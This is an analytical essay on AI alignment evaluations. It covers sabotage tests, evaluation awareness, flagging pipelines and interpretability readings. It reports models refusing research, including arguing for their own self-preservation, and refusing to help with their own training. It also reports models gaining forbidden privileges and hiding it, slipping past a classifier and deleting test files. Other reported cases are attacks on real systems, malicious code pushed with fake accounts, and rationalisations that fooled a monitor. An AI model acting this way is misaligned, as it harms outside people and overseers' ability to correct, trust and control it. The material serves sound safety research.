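Developers increasingly use models as research assistants, and a model that secretly did poor safety work could make later models more dangerous. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models for this tendency: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.

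The team used Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one model plays the user and invents the results of the tested model's actions. Its simulations were often unrealistic, so the team imitated the tools and instructions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. They told the tested model that it worked inside an AI company and had to help monitor or change a model's behaviour. One goal was to make that model less inclined to preserve itself. In some scenarios the tested model had to help change itself, and in some it worked without a user. Every scenario included ways to do the job badly on purpose.

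The team found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. An automated grader flagged a small share of runs, but people reviewed a sample of these and judged every one a false alarm. In most of them, the model had made a less than ideal choice but justified it reasonably. The team's best guess is that the models occasionally misunderstood the scenario, although it couldn't completely rule out sabotage. The lack of confirmed cases also made the grader hard to tune. So the study has no equivalent of the 70% detection rate in the worked example, and a reader can't calculate how much its clean result should lower their suspicion.

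Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 also frequently refused to help. Some of their objections were to the goal of the research. For instance, they often argued that a model's self-preservation can be legitimate in some circumstances. They also objected to taking part in their own training, or said people should approve such broad changes. Outside the tests, Sonnet 4.5 refused to help AISI's researchers format some text for this study.

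An open refusal is very different from sabotage, because the developer knows that the work hasn't been done. But a refusal also leaves less evidence of what the model would do if it accepted the task, since a record without sabotage covers only the tasks that the model accepted. Petri reduces this problem by going back to an earlier point in the conversation and trying another approach.

To check how realistic the simulation was, the team used it to rerun tasks from records of AISI staff using Claude Code. Asked which of two records came from a test, the best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But models could still tell the sabotage scenarios from ordinary use, often because the stakes were so high. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes two sources of test awareness, the environment and the task. Better simulation had mostly solved the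 problem with the environment but not the one with the task.

Some tasks may inevitably make a model suspect it is being tested, because models don't yet do much of the high-stakes work that testers worry about. Souly and colleagues argue that the model's behaviour in the test is still a fair guide if it would be just as suspicious of the same task in real use. That seems right, but only while the model has no other way to tell a test from real use. A model that gradually learned that such requests were genuine in real use might become less careful there.

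The early Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 17.1% of cases when it reasoned before answering, compared with 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. But it was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at recognising some tests when the team asked the models directly, so the lower rate may not mean it was less aware of them. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but this is much weaker evidence than a zero from one of the Claude models would have been, because the team couldn't read GPT-5's chain of thought.

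Souly and colleagues describe their result as initial evidence against a tendency to sabotage safety research. They tried a limited set of scenarios, didn't test for other kinds of sabotage, and say that a model might act only when it was very confident of escaping detection. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that the models don't sabotage whatever research they object to, since the scenarios gave them many reasons to object and two models did so openly. It is much weaker evidence that they wouldn't commit sabotage later, if they were surer of escaping detection.

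### More realistic tests

Anthropic treated Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested as an urgent reason to make its tests more realistic. Many of the scenarios were so extreme that a person familiar with such tests would also have recognised them. Kumari reports that more recent tests start from transcripts of real work inside the company and use realistic computer systems. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic describes some "concerning hints" of evaluation awareness, and says the model also had a habit of reasoning about how graders would judge its answers. Both appeared to have only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

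Anthropic is more cautious in its August 2026 risk report. According to Kumari, the company says that its methods for measuring how consistently models recognise tests are imperfect, and that models may do so more consistently than its researchers believe. If so, clean results would be weaker evidence of alignment than they appear. Models might also understand the company's monitoring better than researchers think.

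Anthropic nevertheless argues that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its alignment tests. Mowshowitz replies that it would undermine them much more if a model were dangerously misaligned. The worked example supports his point, because the detection rate depends only on how harmful models behave in the test. Evidence that most models behave much the same when they recognise a test doesn't show that a harmful one would. The experiment with the reward-hacking model is more relevant, and the difference there was significant.

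Because of these doubts, Anthropic also relies on evidence that doesn't depend on realistic tests, such as monitoring models while people use them. Searches of past model behaviour can miss incidents too. When Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for unauthorised access to outside systems, it found three incidents. It later found that the search had missed some transcripts of runs with internet access, and those contained a fourth.

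## What does a warning flag show?

A warning flag shows that something in a case matched a rule, and someone still has to review the case to find out what happened. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search from 141,000 transcripts to about 481 million. In September 2026 it reported that the first stage of the new search had flagged 9.2 million of them, and that these contained the four incidents it already knew about and no others as serious.

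### What sets off a flag

Flags can come from automated review of records, security alerts or readings of a model's internal activity.

In automated review, a program or another model reads the transcript of a finished run and marks anything that fits a description, such as a password search the user never requested. Because it detects words and commands, a reviewer still has to infer whether a flagged command affected a real system, whether anyone had authorised it, and why the model ran it. The absence of a flag doesn't prove that nothing went wrong either. Anthropic tried one of its review monitors on three of the incidents and found that it would probably have missed one.

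Security alerts arrive while the model is running and can stop it. Some detect a simple fact, such as an unexpected internet connection, but not who is responsible for it. In all four incidents, a mistake in setting up the test had left the connection open. Other alerts detect a type of action. Anthropic's cyber classifiers, which stop customers from using Claude for hacking, would have flagged more than 40% of the turns in each of the three incidents, but many of those turns came before the model reached the internet, while it was working on the assigned hacking exercise. In such an exercise, a hacking alert is weak evidence of wrongdoing because a well-behaved model would set it off too. It would be much stronger evidence if the user had asked for help with a spreadsheet. Anthropic leaves these classifiers out of its cyber tests because they flag so much.

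Researchers look for representations of concepts such as concealment in a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. A reading shows that a pattern in these numbers was strong at a particular word. Researchers still have to infer what the pattern represents and whether it influenced what the model did.

### One incident per 2.3 million flags

The first stage of Anthropic's search looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. The transcripts came from many sources, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. In the second stage, Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. These included four incidents, or one per 2.3 million flags.

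Each flag was still fairly strong evidence. Before the first stage, there was one incident per 120 million transcripts, so an incident was about 52 times as likely in a flagged transcript. That is stronger evidence than the failed test in the 5% example, but these incidents were far rarer to begin with.

The first stage was worth running because it removed 98% of the transcripts using little compute. Suppose the second stage wrongly passes one harmless transcript in 10,000 to a human reader. At that rate, people would have about 48,000 false alarms to read if Claude reviewed all 481 million transcripts, compared with about 920 if it reviewed only the remaining 9.2 million.

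A first stage can raise many false alarms because later stages can correct them, but an incident it misses never reaches those stages. Searching for internet access makes sense because a model can't attack an outside company without some connection to it. The search would be much less useful for finding a model that lied to its user, because lying requires no such connection.

The search found all four known incidents, which is some evidence that it works. But a search that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. Anthropic already knew about these incidents when it widened the search, and all four came from tests built by the same outside company, so a different kind of incident might be harder to find.

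The result also doesn't mean that a model has a one in 120 million chance of attacking a real company, because in most of the transcripts it probably had no opportunity to do so.

### The records nobody searched

The first search covered only cyber tests in which Anthropic believed that Claude could have reached the internet. It found one incident per 47,000 transcripts, about 2,500 times the rate in the larger search. If flagged transcripts in that group were 52 times as likely as average to contain an incident, about one in 900 would contain one, compared with one in 2.3 million in the larger search. Reviewers would therefore have far fewer flagged transcripts to read for each incident they found.

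The search missed some transcripts because Anthropic was wrong about which runs had internet access. It had relied on an AI agent to carry out the search so that it could disclose the incidents quickly. Staff noticed the missing transcripts only in August, while gathering records for METR. A more accurate monitor wouldn't have helped, because nobody had run the monitor on those transcripts. When a developer reports that it found no further incidents, readers need to know how it chose the records as well as how well it searched them.

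### Signs of concealment in Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes two sessions in which early versions of the model broke a rule and then covered it up. In one, the model lacked permission to edit some files. It found a way to run code with privileges it wasn't supposed to have, and wrote the code to disable itself afterwards. In a comment in the code, the model explained that this would keep later file comparisons clean. As it ran the cleanup, a pattern that Anthropic had labelled "strategic manipulation" was active. The model's explanation is plausible, and someone who read only the comment might have thought the cleanup was routine.

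Researchers look for such patterns by training a separate program called a sparse autoencoder. It approximates each list of activations, h, as a sum of entries from a large learned dictionary: h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … Each entry d is called a feature, and each a is the strength of that feature. Most strengths are zero for any given list. Anthropic's automated system looks for the features for a concept by generating pairs of examples that differ in that concept and checking which features respond to the difference. Researchers can also examine the texts that activate a feature most strongly and the words it makes the model more likely to write.

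A label such as "strategic manipulation" is therefore a hypothesis that summarises examples. The feature might respond to the topic of manipulation, or to something that often accompanies it. Anthropic found that features sometimes became active simply because the model was reading about a concept or writing fiction involving it, and its monitoring system had to filter out such cases.

During training, the system flagged a transcript if a feature's peak strength was in the top 1% of a comparison set. This threshold would produce flags even for a perfectly behaved model. Anthropic's separate monitoring of Claude Code found clear cover-ups in fewer than one transcript per million. If a concealment feature flagged 1% of those transcripts and never missed a cover-up, fewer than one flag in 10,000 would be correct.

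Feature labels are hypotheses about what the features represent. In another case, the model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. This was a valid solution, but a feature labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* says the model "did the action it perceived as shameful anyway". The reading shows only that a pattern associated with guilt was active, which is much weaker than the article's claim.

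### Testing the labels

Researchers can test a label by changing the feature's strength, as they did with Sonnet 4.5's suspicion of tests. Anthropic tried this on a session in which Mythos Preview lacked the credentials it needed for a task and searched the computer's memory for them. A feature labeled "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search. When researchers weakened the feature, the model used ordinary methods instead. When they strengthened it, the model also searched less, often because it called the task unsafe and refused to continue.

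The experiment shows that the feature affects behaviour, but that a stronger reading doesn't always mean a greater risk. Anthropic thinks the feature represents both the risky action and its negative associations. In some other settings, moderately increasing such a feature made misbehaviour more common, while a larger increase led to refusals.

Researchers can also check whether another method gives the same answer. Anthropic used an activation verbalizer, a model that describes activations in words. Its descriptions for the code that disabled itself included "cleanup to avoid detection". *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) explains the method. One model describes the activations, and a second tries to reconstruct them from the description alone. Training rewards both models for accurate reconstruction,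 and the trained pairs recover about 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

The training doesn't require the descriptions to be true, so when a text mentions a historical dynasty, the verbalizer may falsely claim that the text names a particular king. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it appears at several neighbouring words. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, which announced the method, says that it "does speak for itself", unlike earlier tools whose results needed expert interpretation. That seems too generous given these errors.

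Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions correspond to something that affects the model's output. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, the verbalizer suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's own activations. About half the time, this changed the rhyme as intended, usually to "mouse" or "house".

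For the cover-up, agreement between the feature and the verbalizer is weaker evidence than it seems, because both methods read the activations of closely related models as they processed the same text. Code that gains forbidden privileges and then disables itself would suggest concealment to most programmers, so the verbalizer may have described what the code looked like rather than what the model was trying to do. Anthropic raises a similar doubt about Mythos 5. The verbalizer sometimes described that model as "building a justification for continuing" when the model was writing an argument for continuing.

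The methods also disagree. In one session, a safety classifier blocked part of the model's plan, and the model looked for another way to get the same result. Features for secrecy were active, but the verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model considered its alternative legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features showed the model was getting round a check, not that it thought this was wrong. In another session, the model deleted a test file, and the verbalizer described thoughts about a grader at roughly 10% of the words. The sparse autoencoder showed no matching feature, but Anthropic trusts the verbalizer here and suspects that the autoencoder was too small to have learned one.

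Each explanation is plausible. But if researchers treat agreement between the methods as confirming the label and attribute any disagreement to the limits of a tool, the comparison isn't a severe test in Mayo's sense. They would need to say beforehand what result would count against the label.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that nobody can check such readings against the model's actual beliefs, because those beliefs can't be observed. Researchers can still check that the readings change when they should. For example, Mythos Preview's rate of test awareness was 7.6% in behavioural tests but about 0.3% in ordinary coding sessions.

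The second cover-up allows a rough comparison of this kind. The model was told not to read certain database records, but an overly broad search showed it the answer to its task. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests that it found the answer by accident, and features for cheating became active only after the answer appeared. The model then submitted that answer with a wider margin of error, reasoning openly that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight". That sentence is better evidence of a cover-up than any of the feature readings. A stronger test of the concealment features would compare many cover-ups with cases in which a model tidied up files for honest reasons.

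### How sure is Anthropic?

Anthropic's wording varies within the April system card. The summary says the internal readings indicate that the early versions were "aware their actions were deceptive", but the detailed account of the search for credentials says that neither method clearly shows that the model knew it was doing something wrong.

In September Anthropic called its internal findings about Mythos 5 "inconclusive on their own but weakly suggestive". Mythos 5 had described its surroundings as simulated in 234 of its actions, and in 44 of these (19%) the verbalizer's description indicated that the surroundings were real. With another method, signs of uncertainty appeared at 11.6% of word positions when the model called its surroundings simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text.

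The September wording also seems to fit the April evidence better. The experiment that changed a feature's strength concerned the search for credentials, not the cover-ups. The transcripts alone show that the model hid what it had done. The internal readings matter mainly for the further claim that it knew this was deceptive. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), from the same day as the system card, reports "active obfuscation in rare cases" by earlier versions, a description of their conduct that doesn't depend on that claim. It rates the overall risk as very low, though higher than for previous models.

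Transformer's headline says that Mythos "knows" when it is breaking the rules, but the article explains that the cases were rare and seemed to involve only earlier versions. Anthropic found no clear cover-ups by the final version.

### From a flag to a standing test

A flag concerns a single case. Before testers can look for the same problem in later models, they have to confirm what happened, describe the behaviour in general terms, and create new situations where it could occur. They also need results from earlier models for comparison.

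When Anthropic investigated the incidents, it found biased reasoning, its term for interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action. The company hadn't previously tracked this behaviour closely. Researchers then wrote 12 scenarios that tend to produce it and ran each one five times per model. A grader scored the results from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Most older models had median scores of about 5 to 7. Mythos 5 scored 4, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 each scored 1. Anthropic has since added tests for the behaviours behind the incidents to the checks it runs before each release.

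The new marker doesn't predict harmful actions very well on its own. In a simulated hacking exercise based partly on the incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 21% for Opus 4.6, yet Opus 4.6 had the worse score for biased reasoning. The exercise used an automated tester that tried to provoke bad behaviour, so neither percentage estimates how often harm would occur in ordinary use. But the comparison suggests a low score for biased reasoning can't replace a direct test of what the model does.

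A marker can also lose its value if developers train models directly on it, because the score may improve more than the behaviour. Anthropic kept the biased-reasoning scenarios separate from training for this test. It also says it never used Mythos Preview's feature readings as a direct training signal, although it sometimes fixed training problems it found through those readings.

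## How does a failure come to be reclassified?

In July 2026 Anthropic mostly blamed a faulty test set-up for its models breaking into other organisations' computers. Six weeks later it blamed the models as well. The models' actions were the same in both accounts, but in between, the company had tested the models' written explanations by experiment instead of simply accepting them.

### June to August: an operational failure

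Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June with a system card that described its behaviour in alignment tests as roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8's. Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Mythos Preview and better than all other earlier Claude models.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents from hacking exercises in which a model had to find a hidden piece of data on a practice network. The models were told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left a connection open, and they attacked real systems. Anthropic later wrote that in its first report it had described the incidents as "closer to operational failures", and had said that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation.

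That first guess was sensible. The set-up was faulty, the instructions had given the models a false picture of their situation, and Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. If a model causes damage because it was misled into thinking its actions had no real effects, the damage doesn't show that it is willing to cause real harm.

The explanation for a break-in at Hugging Face changed after the company disclosed it in mid-July. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own test agents. METR then investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

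UK AISI's *Incident Report* followed on 4 August. AISI had run its own hacking exercises 122 times with seven models and given them internet access on purpose. In 10 runs, it found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

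Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the 10 runs. That was 21% of its 43 attempts, compared with one in 35 for Sol. But the runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. A single early decision could therefore have contributed to several of the nine.

AISI was more careful than Anthropic about the cause. Some of its task instructions were faulty and led agents to believe, wrongly, that no permitted solution existed. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But some agents went beyond the task even when they had everything they needed to solve it properly. AISI said that its analysis so far presented "a mixed picture" of whether the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

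### September: testing the explanation

On 9 September Anthropic withdrew its first interpretation of the incidents. It instead attributed them to reasoning biased towards carrying on and to recklessness, meaning a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm. It also said it should have avoided such strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

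The researchers first examined the model's chain of thought in the incident involving Mythos 5. For 72% of its actions, the model's reasoning treated the results of its commands as part of the simulation, and for 27% it did not address whether they were real. It clearly labelled a result as real only three times, about 1%. The researchers then showed each result, without the preceding context, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the results to be from real systems. So the model could recognise evidence that the systems were real, but rarely did so while working on the task.

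Part of that gap is reasonable. The original model had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, and the copies did not receive those instructions. Someone who starts out 99% sure of being in a simulation should still believe it after seeing one genuine-looking web page. But if each result were only 10% more likely on the real internet than in a simulation, about 50 independent results would bring that person to even odds, and Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions.

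The researchers also stopped the transcript at chosen points, inserted a question from a person, and recorded the model's answer. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it acknowledged in up to 88% of answers that its actions might affect real systems. By the time it carried out the plan, this had fallen to nearly zero. It admitted possible harm in 27% of cases when the researchers told it that its answer was private, compared with 13% when they didn't. When it admitted some chance of harm, they asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated, and it stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

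These answers depend on how the researchers phrase the question, and they still come from the model. Resampling relies less on what the model says about itself. The researchers return to a chosen point in the transcript, change one piece of evidence, and rerun the model many times from there to see whether it acts differently. If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought its target was simulated, signs that the target was real should have made it attack less.

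They did change what the model wrote. At the point where it was about to commit to its plan, signs of a real system raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it went ahead about as often as before. Opus 4.7, the model in another of the incidents, responded to different evidence:

| Model | Change to the transcript | Replays in which it went on |
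|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was real | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was real | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

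Opus 4.7 had mistaken a real company for the exercise's fictional one, which had almost the same name. It said in 89% of its answers that the company was real, but in 75% that it had permission to be there. The record of a real business gave it no new information, while the notice contradicted the assumption it was relying on. Its stated reason, though bad, therefore fits its behaviour fairly well. When the researchers asked who had given permission, it admitted every time that nobody had.

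The plain statement stopped Mythos 5 from following its original plan, although in 22% of replays the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Anthropic found this reassuring, but was concerned that nothing less explicit had worked. It suspects the model kept going partly because it had already started. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns after reading it.

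Resampling also made one apparently good decision look less reassuring. An internal research model had broken into a company's system, recognised the company's name and stopped. When the researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. If each block of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time. But if the same reasoning led it to carry on each time, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which of these is closer to the truth.

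The method has weaknesses of its own. Another model has to invent the results of the replayed commands, and each replay begins after the model has already done much of what the researchers are trying to explain. Anthropic says it trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. That seems odd after its mistake in July, which the resampling results exposed. Those results also compare the same model under different conditions, so errors in the automated grading matter less.

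### October: AISI's replays

Anthropic and AISI published separate analyses of the AISI incident on 23 October. They had shared findings while they worked, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two teams had not communicated. Both organisations have also asked METR for independent reviews. Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR has an initial eight weeks to review Anthropic's own incidents, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. AISI was still sharing its transcripts with METR in October.

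Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers all nine Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that when the company replayed the main transcript from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. The difference is large, but the comparison is slightly uneven because Mythos 5 was continuing its own work, while the others were continuing work that a different model had begun. Anthropic had warned in September that such replays don't reliably show how a model would behave if it had started the task itself.

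In AISI's analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), researchers changed the evidence in another way. On long tasks, the software around a model periodically replaces its working record with a summary to save space. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code, removed misleading words such as "persona", and inserted up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns in a simulator or asked it about the situation.

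After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually wrote that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it continued to attack, or prepare to attack, in all 25 runs that included all 16 clarifications. With so few runs, the true rate could be as low as about 89%. The clarifications implied that it shouldn't attack, but they had no visible effect on whether it did. When the researchers added a section explicitly prohibiting attacks, it usually stopped, but continued in three of 25 runs.

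Five of the six other models in the main comparison also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person. The sixth, Opus 5.5, never attacked. This result depends on which question the models were asked. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether a real person would be harmed, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

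A direct question makes a model consider something it may never have considered while working, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the models knew what they were doing and didn't care. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In many of the others, the models may not have thought about harm, which is careless but different from overriding a known objection.

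### What a model's word is worth

The researchers also assessed Mythos 5's arguments that the maintainer was simulated, and listed 15 kinds of invalid justification. The most common, in 90% of its answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which the model thought the testers had planted. Many human programmers keep such files. Some arguments were circular, for example that the exercise must have a solution, so this route must be the intended one. Mythos 5 also cited the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were artificial, although Anthropic had released the model that year.

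Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning; Anthropic calls much the same problem biased reasoning. Their first reason for the term is that Mythos 5 produced more invalid justifications than less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Their second is that every invalid justification they found favoured the conclusion that let the model carry on.

The researchers' second reason is weaker than it looks. Because the maintainer was real, they would have been more likely to overlook a poor argument for that conclusion. They also drew up their list from answers they had already seen. A fairer test would include cases in which the target was simulated but the model could continue only by concluding that it was real. If Mythos 5 then gave bad arguments that the target was real, the diagnosis would be much more secure. If it still argued that the target was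 simulated, it might just have a habit of assuming that everything is a test.

Anthropic has some evidence of such a habit in Mythos 5. Many training tasks use imitation websites, and the model sometimes justified reckless or dishonest actions there by saying, correctly, that the site wasn't real. This happened in about 0.025% of training episodes and became less common as training went on, so training doesn't seem to have rewarded it consistently. Anthropic couldn't identify a single root cause.

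The July explanation holds only if Mythos 5 believed that it was in a simulation, had reasonable grounds for that belief, and attacked because of it. The comparison with fresh copies and the list of invalid justifications are evidence that the grounds were not reasonable. The replays are evidence that the belief did not cause the attack, since the model continued attacking at the same rate when it wrote that the target might be real. It is harder to determine whether the model believed what it wrote. People can sincerely believe something they have talked themselves into, and Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

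A model that attacks a target is misaligned whether it rationalizes the attack or is indifferent to the target, because the damage is the same. But accepting the model's rationalization can make the damage harder to detect. In the September case, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to classify the activity as permitted. When the researchers gave the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%.

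### Better training or better recognition of tests?

AISI also built 100 new simulated exercises to find out how widespread the behaviour was. Each began with a summary of earlier failed attempts, and the researchers recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also read the models' reasoning to see why the other attempts had stopped short:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for stopping short |
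|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

The two zeros in the table mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it found no way to succeed, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might not have stopped. Opus 4.8's figure may also be too low, since it ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

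The Claude models released after Mythos 5 did much better. Järviniemi and colleagues say that, given the limits of their evidence, they "cannot confidently attribute" the improvement to better alignment rather than greater awareness of the test. In September, Anthropic hypothesised that improved training explained why biased reasoning had decreased, and warned that its simulated tests might not predict behaviour in the real world. These statements conflict less than XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) suggests, which describes Anthropic as crediting improved training and AISI as crediting recognition of the test.

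Part of the case for training comes from an experiment in which Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued training it in two ways, one with more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits. In some of these tasks, the goal is impossible and the model earns a reward only for accepting that. On the company's 10-point scale for biased reasoning, the median score improved from 6 at the start of the experiment to 4 for the finished Mythos 5 and 2 for the version with the extra tasks.

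Anthropic had trained a version of Mythos 5 with a few early tasks of this kind, but released one without them. Its alignment tests at the time showed a small decline in the released version, within the normal variation between training runs. The company treated the decline as noise in June, and staff found that version much more usable. By September the decline looked more like a warning, and the company is now reasonably confident that releasing that version was a mistake.

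The argument that the models recognized the test is based on their reasoning. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of AISI's runs, while the newer Claude models did so far more often. In the earlier replays, such suspicions generally led Opus 5.5 not to attack, and AISI thinks they may partly explain its perfect record.

These explanations are compatible, and Anthropic's experiment doesn't fully separate them. The extra training tasks resemble the alignment tests, since both can involve a goal that the model can't reach by permitted means. The training could have taught the model to respect limits, to recognise that kind of test, or both. A more informative experiment would suppress the newer models' internal signs of test awareness, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, and repeat AISI's 100 exercises. If the attacks stayed rare, learned respect for limits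 would be the better explanation, though the suppression might miss some awareness.

What a model is aware of also matters. A model that suspects it is in an alignment test can look safer than it is. But if it decides its targets are fake, it may behave worse than it would towards real ones and look more dangerous than it is. A model can have both thoughts in the same run.

### Should misbehaviour in a simulation count?

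AISI advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's output describes its surroundings as simulated. Mythos 5's output described real people this way, so such a description does not reliably show whether anyone could get hurt. These descriptions also appear in ordinary work. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that they occurred in 0.76% of its internal traffic. If evaluators excused every attack accompanied by such a description, they would be excusing the same reasoning that preceded the real attacks.

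The main objection is that a model that concludes a simulated test is simulated is right. People who shoot strangers in a video game don't usually do so in the street, so an evaluator would learn very little about them from the game. Anthropic makes a milder version of this point about its own tests, saying that if the simulation is recognisable, the model's conclusion is justified and its behaviour is less concerning. In Anthropic's replication of the incidents, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did serious harm only after stating that the environment was simulated.

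AISI itself gives such statements some weight. It left GPT-6 Astra out of the main analysis of its replays because Astra was too aware of the simulation for the researchers to trust the results. In the 100 new exercises, Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were made up. AISI accepts that the model might behave differently with real internet access.

The advice makes most sense as a claim about how much to discount the evidence. Suppose a model that would attack real people also attacks in 60% of simulated tests while calling them fake, and a model that attacks only targets it has correctly recognised as fake does so in 30%. The first model is twice as likely to attack, so an attack raises a 5% suspicion that a model is of the first kind to a little under 10%. Now suppose testers strengthen the signs of reality until the second model attacks in only 3% of tests, while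 the first still attacks in 45%. The first model is now 15 times as likely to attack, so an attack raises the suspicion from 5% to 44%. A model's statement that a test is fake shouldn't on its own decide whether the behaviour counts. Testers can find out how much the statement matters by changing the evidence the model sees, as both organisations did with Mythos 5.

Correctly recognizing a simulation answers only the complaint that a model hurt real people. AISI points out that Astra's attacks went beyond what its task allowed, whether or not anybody real was involved. A company that wants its agents to stay within their instructions would want to know about this.

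### Known in kind, new in severity

Anthropic argued in September that its four incidents were more severe than anything it had reported before, but weren't a new kind of misalignment. Its earlier tests had found milder examples. Claude Fable 5, for instance, had described price-fixing as unethical, but then joined in it during a simulated business exercise and rationalised it. In each of the four incidents, a single model pursued the task it was given. Anthropic found no hidden goals, no cooperation between agents and no attempts to conceal evidence.

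AISI's incident fits this description less well. When someone publicly questioned the malicious code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless, and one agent left messages offering to work with others on the same exercise. AISI called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new", and said it had never seen a model try to manipulate real people in this way. Anthropic had already reported some concealment in April, when it said early versions of Mythos Preview covered up their rule-breaking. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, Anthropic said in October that the failures in AISI's incident "speak to wider issues with the model's conduct in evaluation settings".

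If the failures were of a known kind, Anthropic's tests had found the right tendencies but given a poor idea of how far they could go. The company says it had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has since built one in simulation, and Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. Opus 4.8, whose alignment the system card had described in June as roughly comparable to that of Mythos 5, did so in 39%.

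## How do developers turn results into a risk level?

Developers have to decide what to do with a model while people still disagree about what its test results mean. Most large developers set thresholds in advance and promise stronger safeguards for any model that crosses one. Some also publish risk reports, in which they argue for an overall rating such as "low".

### Crossing a threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches High until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

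A model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers, in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

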